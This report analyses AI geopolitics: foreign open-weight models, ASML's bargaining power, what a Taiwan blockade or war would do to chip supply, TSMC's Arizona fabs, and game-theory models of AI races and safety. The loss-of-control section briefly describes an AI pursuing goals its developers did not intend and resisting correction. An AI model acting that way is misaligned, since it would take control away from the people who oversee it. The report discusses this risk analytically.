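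Governments can already run a large foreign model on a fairly small number of chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 35 H100s. A few dozen chips could therefore run the model for a ministry, though serving a whole population would take far more.

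The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones in some areas that matter to governments. British and American testers had models carry out a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. China could also stop its companies from publishing later models. A country that relies on open-weight models keeps what it has downloaded, but it may fall behind.

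Some countries are in a stronger position because the large powers need something they make. South Korea dominates the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and has several AI developers of its own. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country's government and four of its companies. Countries without such an industry may still serve as intermediaries. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that because the United States and China cannot easily verify each other's AI systems, countries such as Singapore could gain influence by certifying and auditing them.

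### What ASML gives Europe

ASML gives Europe the strongest bargaining position of any region outside the United States and East Asia, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML's EUV machines. Several critical parts of these machines are also European, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies.

Europe would struggle to use this power against the United States. The Dutch government, not the European Union, decides on ASML's export licences. If it blocked new sales, TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already has, and chip shortages would appear only years later. Withholding spare parts and service would hurt sooner, but it would also cut the supply of chips to Europe, which has no foundry that could replace TSMC. ASML also makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by blocking their export.

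So far, the United States has mostly been the one applying pressure, persuading the Dutch government to limit ASML's sales to China. The Netherlands could have asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models in return, and could still do so the next time Washington wants tighter controls. Such a bargain is more credible than a threat to stop supplying TSMC, because the Netherlands would be offering help it is free to refuse.

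Although ASML is European, Europe cannot develop AI independently, because its companies must still buy accelerators designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. That sum would buy roughly 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each, about as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years, but it would leave nothing for buildings, electricity or staff.

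## Taiwan's factories and the risk of war

TSMC's headquarters and many of its factories are less than 100 miles from China, whose government claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but deliberately avoids saying whether it would fight for the island. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks war is probably not imminent but that the risk is rising. If fighting broke out, most of the world's production of AI chips could stop within weeks, even if neither side wanted production to stop.

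### What a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion would do

A quarantine would be the mildest of the three. China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan and present this as customs enforcement. In *Report Launch* (2025), a discussion of war games run by the Washington think tank CSIS, former US Pacific Fleet commander Scott Swift explains that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is legally an act of war. Because China regards Taiwan as a domestic matter, it could call even fairly aggressive measures a quarantine.

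Finished chips are light and usually leave Taiwan by air, so inspections at the ports would not directly stop them. Fuel, however, has to come by sea. Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), a report on an exercise by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Almost half of Taiwan's electricity comes from liquefied natural gas (LNG), and the island can store only a few weeks' supply. Another 30% comes from coal, which it can stockpile for a few months.

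FDD estimates that without LNG Taiwan would lose half of its grid capacity, and its government would have to choose between supplying homes and hospitals and supplying chip factories. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. If the supply halved, TSMC would need about a fifth of what was left, and the government might allow that for a while. A short quarantine might not reduce the supply that much. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a quarantine that lasts several weeks, in which American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. TSMC could probably keep producing through most of it.

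A full blockade of Taiwan would cut off its fuel and eventually stop its chipmaking. CSIS ran 26 war games, each covering up to 20 weeks. It first worked out what would happen if no ships got through. Taiwan's coal would run out in the ninth week, and its electricity output would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). If Taiwan had built up stocks and prepared its economy beforehand, it would still have about 80% of its electricity in the eighth week.

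American help would restore the supply, but only with heavy losses. In one war game, the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys from Japan while China attacked them offshore. Electricity fell to 35% of normal before it recovered, and the defenders lost more than a hundred merchant ships and hundreds of aircraft.

Under a blockade, chip output would probably fall faster than the electricity supply, because a fab needs steady power day and night. After a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to normal. Fabs also need imported chemicals and gases. When conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies in spring 2026, TSMC said that it held safety stocks of helium and hydrogen and bought them from several regions. It also said that the government had secured enough LNG until at least May. A blockade would be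 much harder to withstand than that disruption, during which ships from elsewhere could still reach Taiwan.

An invasion would add physical damage. Bloomberg Economics expects that China would begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks and would also surround the island. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial centres, so even accurate missiles could hit fabs or the power lines and water pipes that supply them. Engineers might also refuse to work under fire.

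### Why captured factories would probably not keep running

If Chinese troops captured TSMC's fabs undamaged, they would still need foreign parts, chemicals, software and technicians to run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable for this reason. Liu wanted to discourage an attack, but SMIC's experience supports his claim. SMIC has struggled to make advanced chips without full access to foreign equipment, even in peacetime and with its own staff.

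EUV machines would be the hardest to keep running. ASML's engineers service them regularly, and only ASML can supply many of the parts. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely. Bloomberg Economics thinks the US might extend its export controls to Taiwan even if China took the island without a fight.

The factories would also lose their customers. TSMC's chief financial officer told NPR that the company earned 70% of its revenue in the United States in 2025. Nvidia and Apple would not send their designs to a foundry under Chinese military control, and American law would probably forbid them from doing so.

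China could still gain something from invading Taiwan. TSMC's older 7 nm lines use DUV machines, which SMIC's engineers know well. Documents, spare machines and any TSMC staff who stayed could also help Chinese foundries over several years. But an invasion would be a very poor way to get a working supply of frontier AI chips.

### What economists expect a conflict to cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. The table shows this estimate, the estimates for two milder scenarios, and the main assumptions behind all three.

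| | War | Blockade | Higher tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | Down 75% outside China | Down 60% | No large shock |
| Output of other industries that use chips | Down 65% outside China | Down 30% | No large shock |
| Trade between the US and China | None | 50% tariffs | 25% tariffs |
| World GDP | −9.6% | −5.3% | −0.2% |
| China's GDP | −11% | −8.9% | −0.6% |
| US GDP | −6.6% | −3.2% | −0.2% |
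| Taiwan's GDP | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% | Not given |

In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes 32% of the world's capacity for making older kinds of chips. Industries in China that use chips still face a 30% shortfall. Bloomberg Economics assumes that both the war and the blockade last a year so that they are easier to compare, though it thinks a war of a few months is more plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner. It leaves out nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese mainland.

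The model's most important assumption is that an industry's output falls in proportion to its supply of chips, because a car with one chip missing cannot leave the factory. The model may overstate the losses if companies have stockpiles of chips or can redesign their products, and understate them if Taiwan's chips are irreplaceable. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. The model may also understate a crash in AI shares.

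These figures are a poor guide to the loss of AI chips in particular. Bloomberg Economics assumes, using data from 2024, that Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of chips at the nodes used for AI. That estimate is more relevant to accelerators, although it includes the small share made in Arizona.

### AI developers without Taiwan

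Chips already in data centres would keep working, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on serving their models and training new ones. But server makers would soon run out of chips for new machines. To make a training run larger, a developer would have to take chips from serving users or from other research. The stock of chips would shrink slowly as some failed, though better algorithms would still bring progress.

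Nobody has a full count of American or Chinese chips, so the effect on the balance between the two countries can only be illustrated. Suppose that when production stops, American developers have the equivalent of 20 million H100s and Chinese developers have 4 million. The five-to-one ratio matches Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI supercomputers, and 20 million is slightly less than its estimate of Nvidia's output for 2026. Suppose also that Huawei keeps adding the equivalent of a million H100s a year, roughly what Epoch AI expects in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory.

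- If TSMC had kept running and American developers had added 20 million a year, they would have had 60 million after two years and China 6 million, a ratio of ten to one.
- With TSMC's production stopped, they would still have 20 million and China 6 million, a ratio of 3.3 to one.

In a two-year halt, the United States would therefore lose most of its growing advantage, but China would not pull ahead. At a million a year, China would need 16 years to catch up. If Huawei reached the 12 to 18 million a year in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, it could close the gap in about a year.

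TSMC's factory in Arizona could change this result. If it used 10,000 wafers a month for Nvidia's B200, at the 13 chips per wafer assumed earlier, it would make about 1.6 million chips a year, equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s, or four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But in January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Until that plant is running, Intel or another company would have to package the dies. The high-bandwidth memory would have to come mostly from South Korea, where a war would probably disrupt industry too.

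China's supply is just as uncertain. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT use imported chemicals, which Japan and the United States would probably cut off in a war. If Huawei's production stopped as well, the ratio would stay near five to one. China could take the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong if they were still there, but its companies would lose the clusters they rent abroad. The length of the halt matters more than these factors. A two-month blockade would delay new AI clusters, while losing the fabs could slow the growth of clusters for years.

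### The silicon shield

NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* describes the chip industry's long-standing reputation as a "silicon shield" that keeps Taiwan safe. In this view, China would hesitate to attack because its own factories need Taiwanese chips, and the United States would help Taiwan because American companies need them even more.

The loss estimates give the first part some support. In the blockade scenario, China's GDP falls by 8.9%, which Bloomberg Economics attributes mainly to the lack of chips. Its earlier article, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024), estimated the cost of a war at $10 trillion and argued that such a high cost gave all sides a strong reason to avoid a crisis.

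But Chinese leaders may care more about unification than about the economy. The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification, and Bloomberg Economics thinks the Party would be most likely to attack if it believed Taiwan was about to separate for good. A leader in that position might accept a deep recession. The US Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict* says it is unclear how much damage Xi Jinping would accept. Even if Taiwan made no chips, Beijing would have strong reasons for caution, because a war would end China's trade with the United States and might fail.

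The second part of the argument is also weaker than it looks. If Washington wanted chips above all, it might press Taiwan to make concessions to China, because fighting would stop the factories. In FDD's summer 2025 exercise, the team playing Taiwan warned its customers that Chinese pressure could cause chip shortages. The American team, modelled on the Trump administration, responded by offering liquefied natural gas in exchange for Taiwanese investment in the United States, which could include more chip factories. It sent no warships in that round. A game cannot predict what a president would do, but it shows that the United States would not necessarily defend Taiwan just because it needs Taiwan's chips.

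Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. But China would gain little from the factories anyway, so the threat would add little to what China would lose by attacking, and Taiwan would be threatening its own livelihood.

### Whether chip controls make an attack cheaper

Some critics of American export controls argue that the controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". Chinese companies that cannot order AI chips from TSMC would lose less if its production stopped, while their American competitors would lose their main supply. A Chinese government that feared American AI might even see a blockade as a way to slow its development.

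The export controls have probably only slightly reduced the economic damage China would suffer if it attacked Taiwan. Xiaomi, Oppo and other Chinese phone makers still buy Qualcomm and MediaTek processors, most of which TSMC makes, and Chinese carmakers and electronics firms use many older Taiwanese chips. Huawei, which has had to find other suppliers since 2020, would suffer less. China's AI industry also still depended on Taiwan in 2026, because TSMC made the Nvidia accelerators that Chinese data centres were receiving. This dependence will shrink if Nvidia's sales to China stay suspended and Huawei's output grows.

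The controls could matter more by raising what China might gain from halting TSMC's production. In the illustration above, a two-year halt cuts the American advantage in AI chips to a third of what it would have been. The wider that advantage would otherwise become, the more a halt would narrow it. But a blockade would leave the United States with all the chips it already had, and China would risk a war and a severe recession. Sabotage would delay American AI projects with much less risk to China. Stopping TSMC is therefore unlikely to be enough reason for China to attack, though it could make an attack more attractive to a leader who already had other reasons.

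Opponents of the shield theory argue that dependence on Taiwan's chips never restrained Beijing much. China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC existed, when it lacked the ships to do so and faced a far stronger US Navy. More recently, China increased its military pressure on Taiwan while Chinese companies depended heavily on TSMC. Bloomberg Economics' index of tension in the Taiwan Strait peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The first broad American controls on AI chips came two months later.

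China's reaction to Pelosi's visit is also some evidence of restraint. It held large military exercises and banned imports of Taiwanese citrus fruit and some fish, but it did not restrict the chip trade. Dependence on Taiwanese chips apparently affected Beijing's choice of sanctions, though it did not prevent military threats.

Nobody can observe directly why an invasion has not happened. Swift complains in the CSIS discussion that governments credit their own strategies with deterring an attack without studying whether they did. The evidence fits the view that chips matter less to Beijing than the military balance and its judgement of whether Taiwan is moving toward permanent separation. If so, both claims are partly right, because the controls weaken the shield, but it was never very strong against an invasion.

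### What TSMC is building in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plan began in 2020 with a single fab. By April 2024 it had grown to three fabs at a cost of $65 billion, and the company later raised this to $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the company added $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the new money would probably pay for four or more additional plants, counting packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule.

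| Arizona fab | Process | Progress by autumn 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Built, with machines being installed | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm | Under construction | Before 2030, possibly much sooner |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation | No firm date |

TSMC said in both April and July that its second Arizona fab would make 3 nm chips. Focus Taiwan wrote after the company's October 2026 call that the fab would make 2 nm chips, but this is probably a mistake. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, which covers the same call, mentions no change of process.

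In January 2026 TSMC moved up the start of its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, which is still later than the 2026 date it announced in 2022. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) relays a Taiwanese report that TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines should start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. If the third fab then takes as long as the second to reach volume production, it could do so around the middle of 2028.

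TSMC's newest technology will stay in Taiwan for now. The company starts each new node there because production engineers need to work closely with the research staff. It began making 2 nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025, and Arizona may follow two and a half to three years later. The delay for 3 nm will be nearly five years. Observer reports that 13 of the almost 20 plants TSMC is developing worldwide are in Taiwan.

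Being a node behind matters less for AI chips than for phone chips. TSMC's 4 nm and 3 nm fabs in Arizona should be able to make dies for both Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin from late 2027. Production capacity is a bigger limitation. According to Hartware, factories outside Taiwan could have about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and the United States could have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030.

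### Whether moving production weakens the shield

More chip production in Arizona gives the United States less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop. A president who already doubted that the country should defend Taiwan could find it easier to stay out of a war over the island. Donald Trump said in his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence, and Bloomberg Economics doubts that his scepticism has faded.

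Yet an American government with its own supply of chips could also resist Chinese threats more easily. If a blockade of Taiwan would stop nearly all new AI clusters in the United States, Beijing could threaten one to discourage American intervention. With several fabs and packaging plants working in Arizona, the threat would be weaker, and China would gain less in AI from carrying it out. The United States also has reasons besides chips to help Taiwan, including its alliances with Japan and the Philippines and its wish to limit the Chinese navy's reach.

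Moving production to Arizona changes much less for China. Its phone makers and carmakers could not count on the Arizona factories in a war, because the United States would stop selling to them. Relocation therefore affects the shield mainly by reducing American dependence on Taiwan, and it will do so slowly. Even with 30% of the most advanced capacity in Arizona in 2030, American developers would lose most of their new chips if Taiwan's factories stopped.

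The years before the new plants open may be especially risky, since Taiwan's factories would give China more leverage over American AI in 2027 than in 2030. But China also has reasons to wait, because its military is still growing stronger and its chipmakers are becoming less dependent on imports. These trends probably matter more to Beijing's timing than the opening of a fab in Arizona.

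## What models of a technology race say about safety

If an export control works, American developers get a longer lead over Chinese ones. Supporters often assume that a longer lead makes AI safer, because a developer with no close rival can spend longer testing its systems. Economists and political scientists have examined this assumption with mathematical models of technology races. The models are too simple to predict how likely a disaster is, but they show what the assumption depends on. One of the main factors is how much each side fears the other's victory.

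### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

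A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has two options:

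- **Let the leader win.** The leader succeeds with probability s, so the second team can expect s(1 − e).
- **Overtake by taking fewer precautions.** To get the higher score, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it can expect almost s − Δ.

The second team is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by overtaking, and taking fewer would add avoidable risk. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and apply it to any number of teams by taking Δ as the gap between the best two.

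Complete safety reduces capability by exactly one unit in this model, so Δ is the ratio of the lead to the capability lost to full precautions. Epoch AI estimates that the best models lead open-weight ones by four months, but Δ also depends on how long full precautions would delay the leader, which nobody knows. With a four-month lead, a delay of 20 months would give Δ = 0.2, and a delay of eight months would give Δ = 0.5.

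### When a control adds enmity as well as a lead

The table applies the formula to an imaginary chip control. The numbers are only an illustration, not estimates for the United States and China.

| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| With the control, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 75% | 25% |
| With the control, enmity doubled | 0.3 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

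The control lengthens the lead by half in both cases, so it reduces risk only if enmity rises by less than half, to below 0.6. Enmity might rise if the control convinced Chinese leaders that the United States would use advanced AI against them. They would then have more to fear from an American victory and more reason to take risks to prevent one.

Halving enmity has the same effect in the formula as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. An American promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore improve safety as much as a strong chip control, if China believed it.

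The model assumes equal enmity between all teams, which poorly describes a race among several American companies and several Chinese ones. It can easily be extended to give each rival its own enmity. The leader can then be no safer than the smallest ratio of lead to enmity (Δ/e) among its rivals. Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.375, so the Chinese developer limits the leader's safety even though it is further behind. If the Chinese developer's enmity were 0.4, its ratio would be 0.75. The American competitor would then set the limit, and holding China back further would not make the leader any safer.

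### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means skill matters more than skipping precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give for three sets of numbers.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
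|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on μ.

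More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. A later model also points to danger from having more developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, found that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

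The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets the chance of winning rise more gradually with performance. It finds that states are usually safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is nearly decisive.

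### When a closer race is safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a longer lead can increase the risk, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it never does if enmity stays the same. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, which is still preliminary, two states gradually learn to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version gives a better chance of victory but also a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without any risk.

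Even two equally advanced states may be tempted to deploy a technology before mastering it. Suppose each state's loss is 1 if there is a disaster and e, the level of enmity, if its rival wins. If both wait until one has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing the race, so its expected loss is e/2. Now suppose one state deploys a weak version early. With probability p, this ends the race at once, either in disaster (probability δ) or in victory (probability p − δ). Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and both states go back to waiting. The expected loss for the state that deploys early is δ + (1 − p)e/2, which is less than e/2 when pe > 2δ. If p is 20% and δ is 1%, for example, deploying early lowers its expected loss whenever e is above 0.1.

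A state that is behind understands the technology less well, so it takes a bigger risk if it deploys the same capability. In one of the paper's examples, each attempt by the laggard has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% once it has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* distinguishes two cases:

- **Moderate enmity, or a laggard with little chance of winning.** The laggard waits unless it catches up. A closer race is then more dangerous, because the laggard starts to deploy.
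- **High enmity and a fairly capable laggard.** The laggard gambles on what it has. A closer race is then safer, because a laggard that catches up can achieve the same performance with less risk.

This complicates the case for chip controls, which might persuade China to give up if they leave it far behind but might make it reckless if they leave it slightly behind. DeepSeek's models are only months behind the frontier on standard tests, which suggests that China is behind but fairly capable. But nobody has shown that the Chinese government would gamble with a dangerous system to catch up. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to engineer a particular gap between great powers, and think reducing enmity may be more effective.

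They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the overall risk. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both can wait until the laggard catches up, and then use only the safer version. Reducing the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% could therefore do harm by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to deploy. When enmity is high, states are more likely to deploy their most powerful versions anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

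### Whether a greater danger slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner of a race takes nearly everything, states will not slow down, however severe a disaster would be. A disaster harms a state equally whether it or its rival causes it, so the harm cancels out when the state compares deploying with waiting. This reasoning seems to assume that the rival will deploy anyway. If one state's restraint makes the other more careful, restraint lowers the chance of a disaster, and the severity of that disaster again affects the state's decision.

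*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies' maximum. If either company's capability gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs can depend on what each company expects of the other.

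Their formulas also show when both companies would be better off keeping pace with safety. If both race, profits grow at a rate k, with a constant annual risk of disaster λ. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only gk, but there is no risk. Pacing is worth more to both when λ > (1 − g)k. For example, if racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the threshold is a 5% annual risk of disaster. Even above the threshold, a company may still race, because breaking away alone also lets it take profit from its rival.

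In this model, companies cooperate more easily when they know about each other's capabilities. If a company can hide a new capability for a while before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, teams choose their safety level once and cannot reward a rival's restraint, so knowing more about the rival only helps them decide how much safety to give up.

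In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants to compete in a simple race. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

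Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. An unplanned analysis suggested that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The evidence for the effect of being behind is weaker, because it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. These results fit the idea of a frustrated laggard, but they are limited evidence of how a government would act, partly because a player's recklessness in the game could cause only their own setback.

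### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) carefully set out the view they oppose, that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The case for racing rests on four claims: AGI is possible soon; whoever controls it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival; a country's security therefore depends on who gets that power; and some other country is racing for it or is likely to start.

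Many American supporters add that a democracy should win. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to develop AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If an authoritarian government could use AGI to make its rule permanent, keeping it from winning might justify a considerable risk of accident.

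Some also argue that racing is good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use a healthy lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment. The formula s = Δ/e supports his argument, because the leader uses its whole lead for precautions. Another argument is that safety researchers need the most capable systems, to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow their work too.

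The same formula also shows a problem with the claim that the safest developer should win. A careful developer that is comfortably ahead can take more precautions than a reckless one, but in a close race it must either cut its precautions to Δ/e or let a less careful rival overtake it. The size of its lead therefore limits how much its good intentions help, unless it can persuade the rival to slow down too.

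Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a country which pauses alone loses relative security. The table shows a country's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma before and after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

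| What the two countries do | Payoff in the case for racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The revision lowers the payoff when both sides race, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because AGI might not bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back. Both choices give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races.

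Their argument therefore depends on whether a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose that if the country races, its rival has a 90% chance of racing too. Racing then has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back is worth more if it lowers the rival's chance of racing to below 60%. They warn against taking the exact payoffs seriously, but the calculation shows how much a country might need to influence its rival for their argument to hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that the answer may depend on whether the country is ahead, since the leader can pause from a position of strength while the laggard is tempted to cut corners.

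### Losing, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. If American pressure made China race harder, the United States could help bring about the outcome it fears. Supporters of racing can reply that holding back also risks defeat, so this danger is a reason against racing only if restraint makes China less likely to compete.

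War is the second danger. A race could lead armies to automate more decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each side could believe it would win. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would readily start a war with a nuclear power over a technology many officials still regard as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan's chip factories.

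The third danger is loss of control. An AI system more capable than any human might pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist attempts to correct it. Racing would leave less time to prevent this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. This is a good answer to the argument that safety research needs frontier systems, since researchers need time with them as well as access. The likelihood of losing control is highly uncertain. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043, though such AI could appear without humans losing control to it.

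Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. The plan requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms or lose a confrontation. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on such power could help a would-be dictator at home. These objections weaken the plan, but its main attraction remains that a developer with a long lead has time to stop and test.

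Whether racing is worse than losing to an authoritarian rival depends on the risks. Someone who thinks that AI is fairly easy to control and that China will race anyway can reasonably prefer to race. But the winner could also lose control of its AI, and a democratic government could not protect anyone's freedom with a system it did not control.

### Leaks and shared research

Armstrong and colleagues treat the lead as fixed. In the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a laggard can catch up, but only through its own research. In practice, it can also copy published methods, train on the leader's answers or steal the leader's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. If a theft known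 to both sides cut the lead in the earlier illustration from 0.3 to 0.1 while enmity stayed at 0.8, the risk would rise from 62.5% to 87.5%. Better security could therefore reduce the danger without giving the leader more chips.

Leaks also make a decisive advantage less likely. If such an advantage requires AI many generations ahead of the rival's, a country whose secrets keep leaking may never get far enough ahead, and it would then have taken the risks of a race without gaining the advantage.

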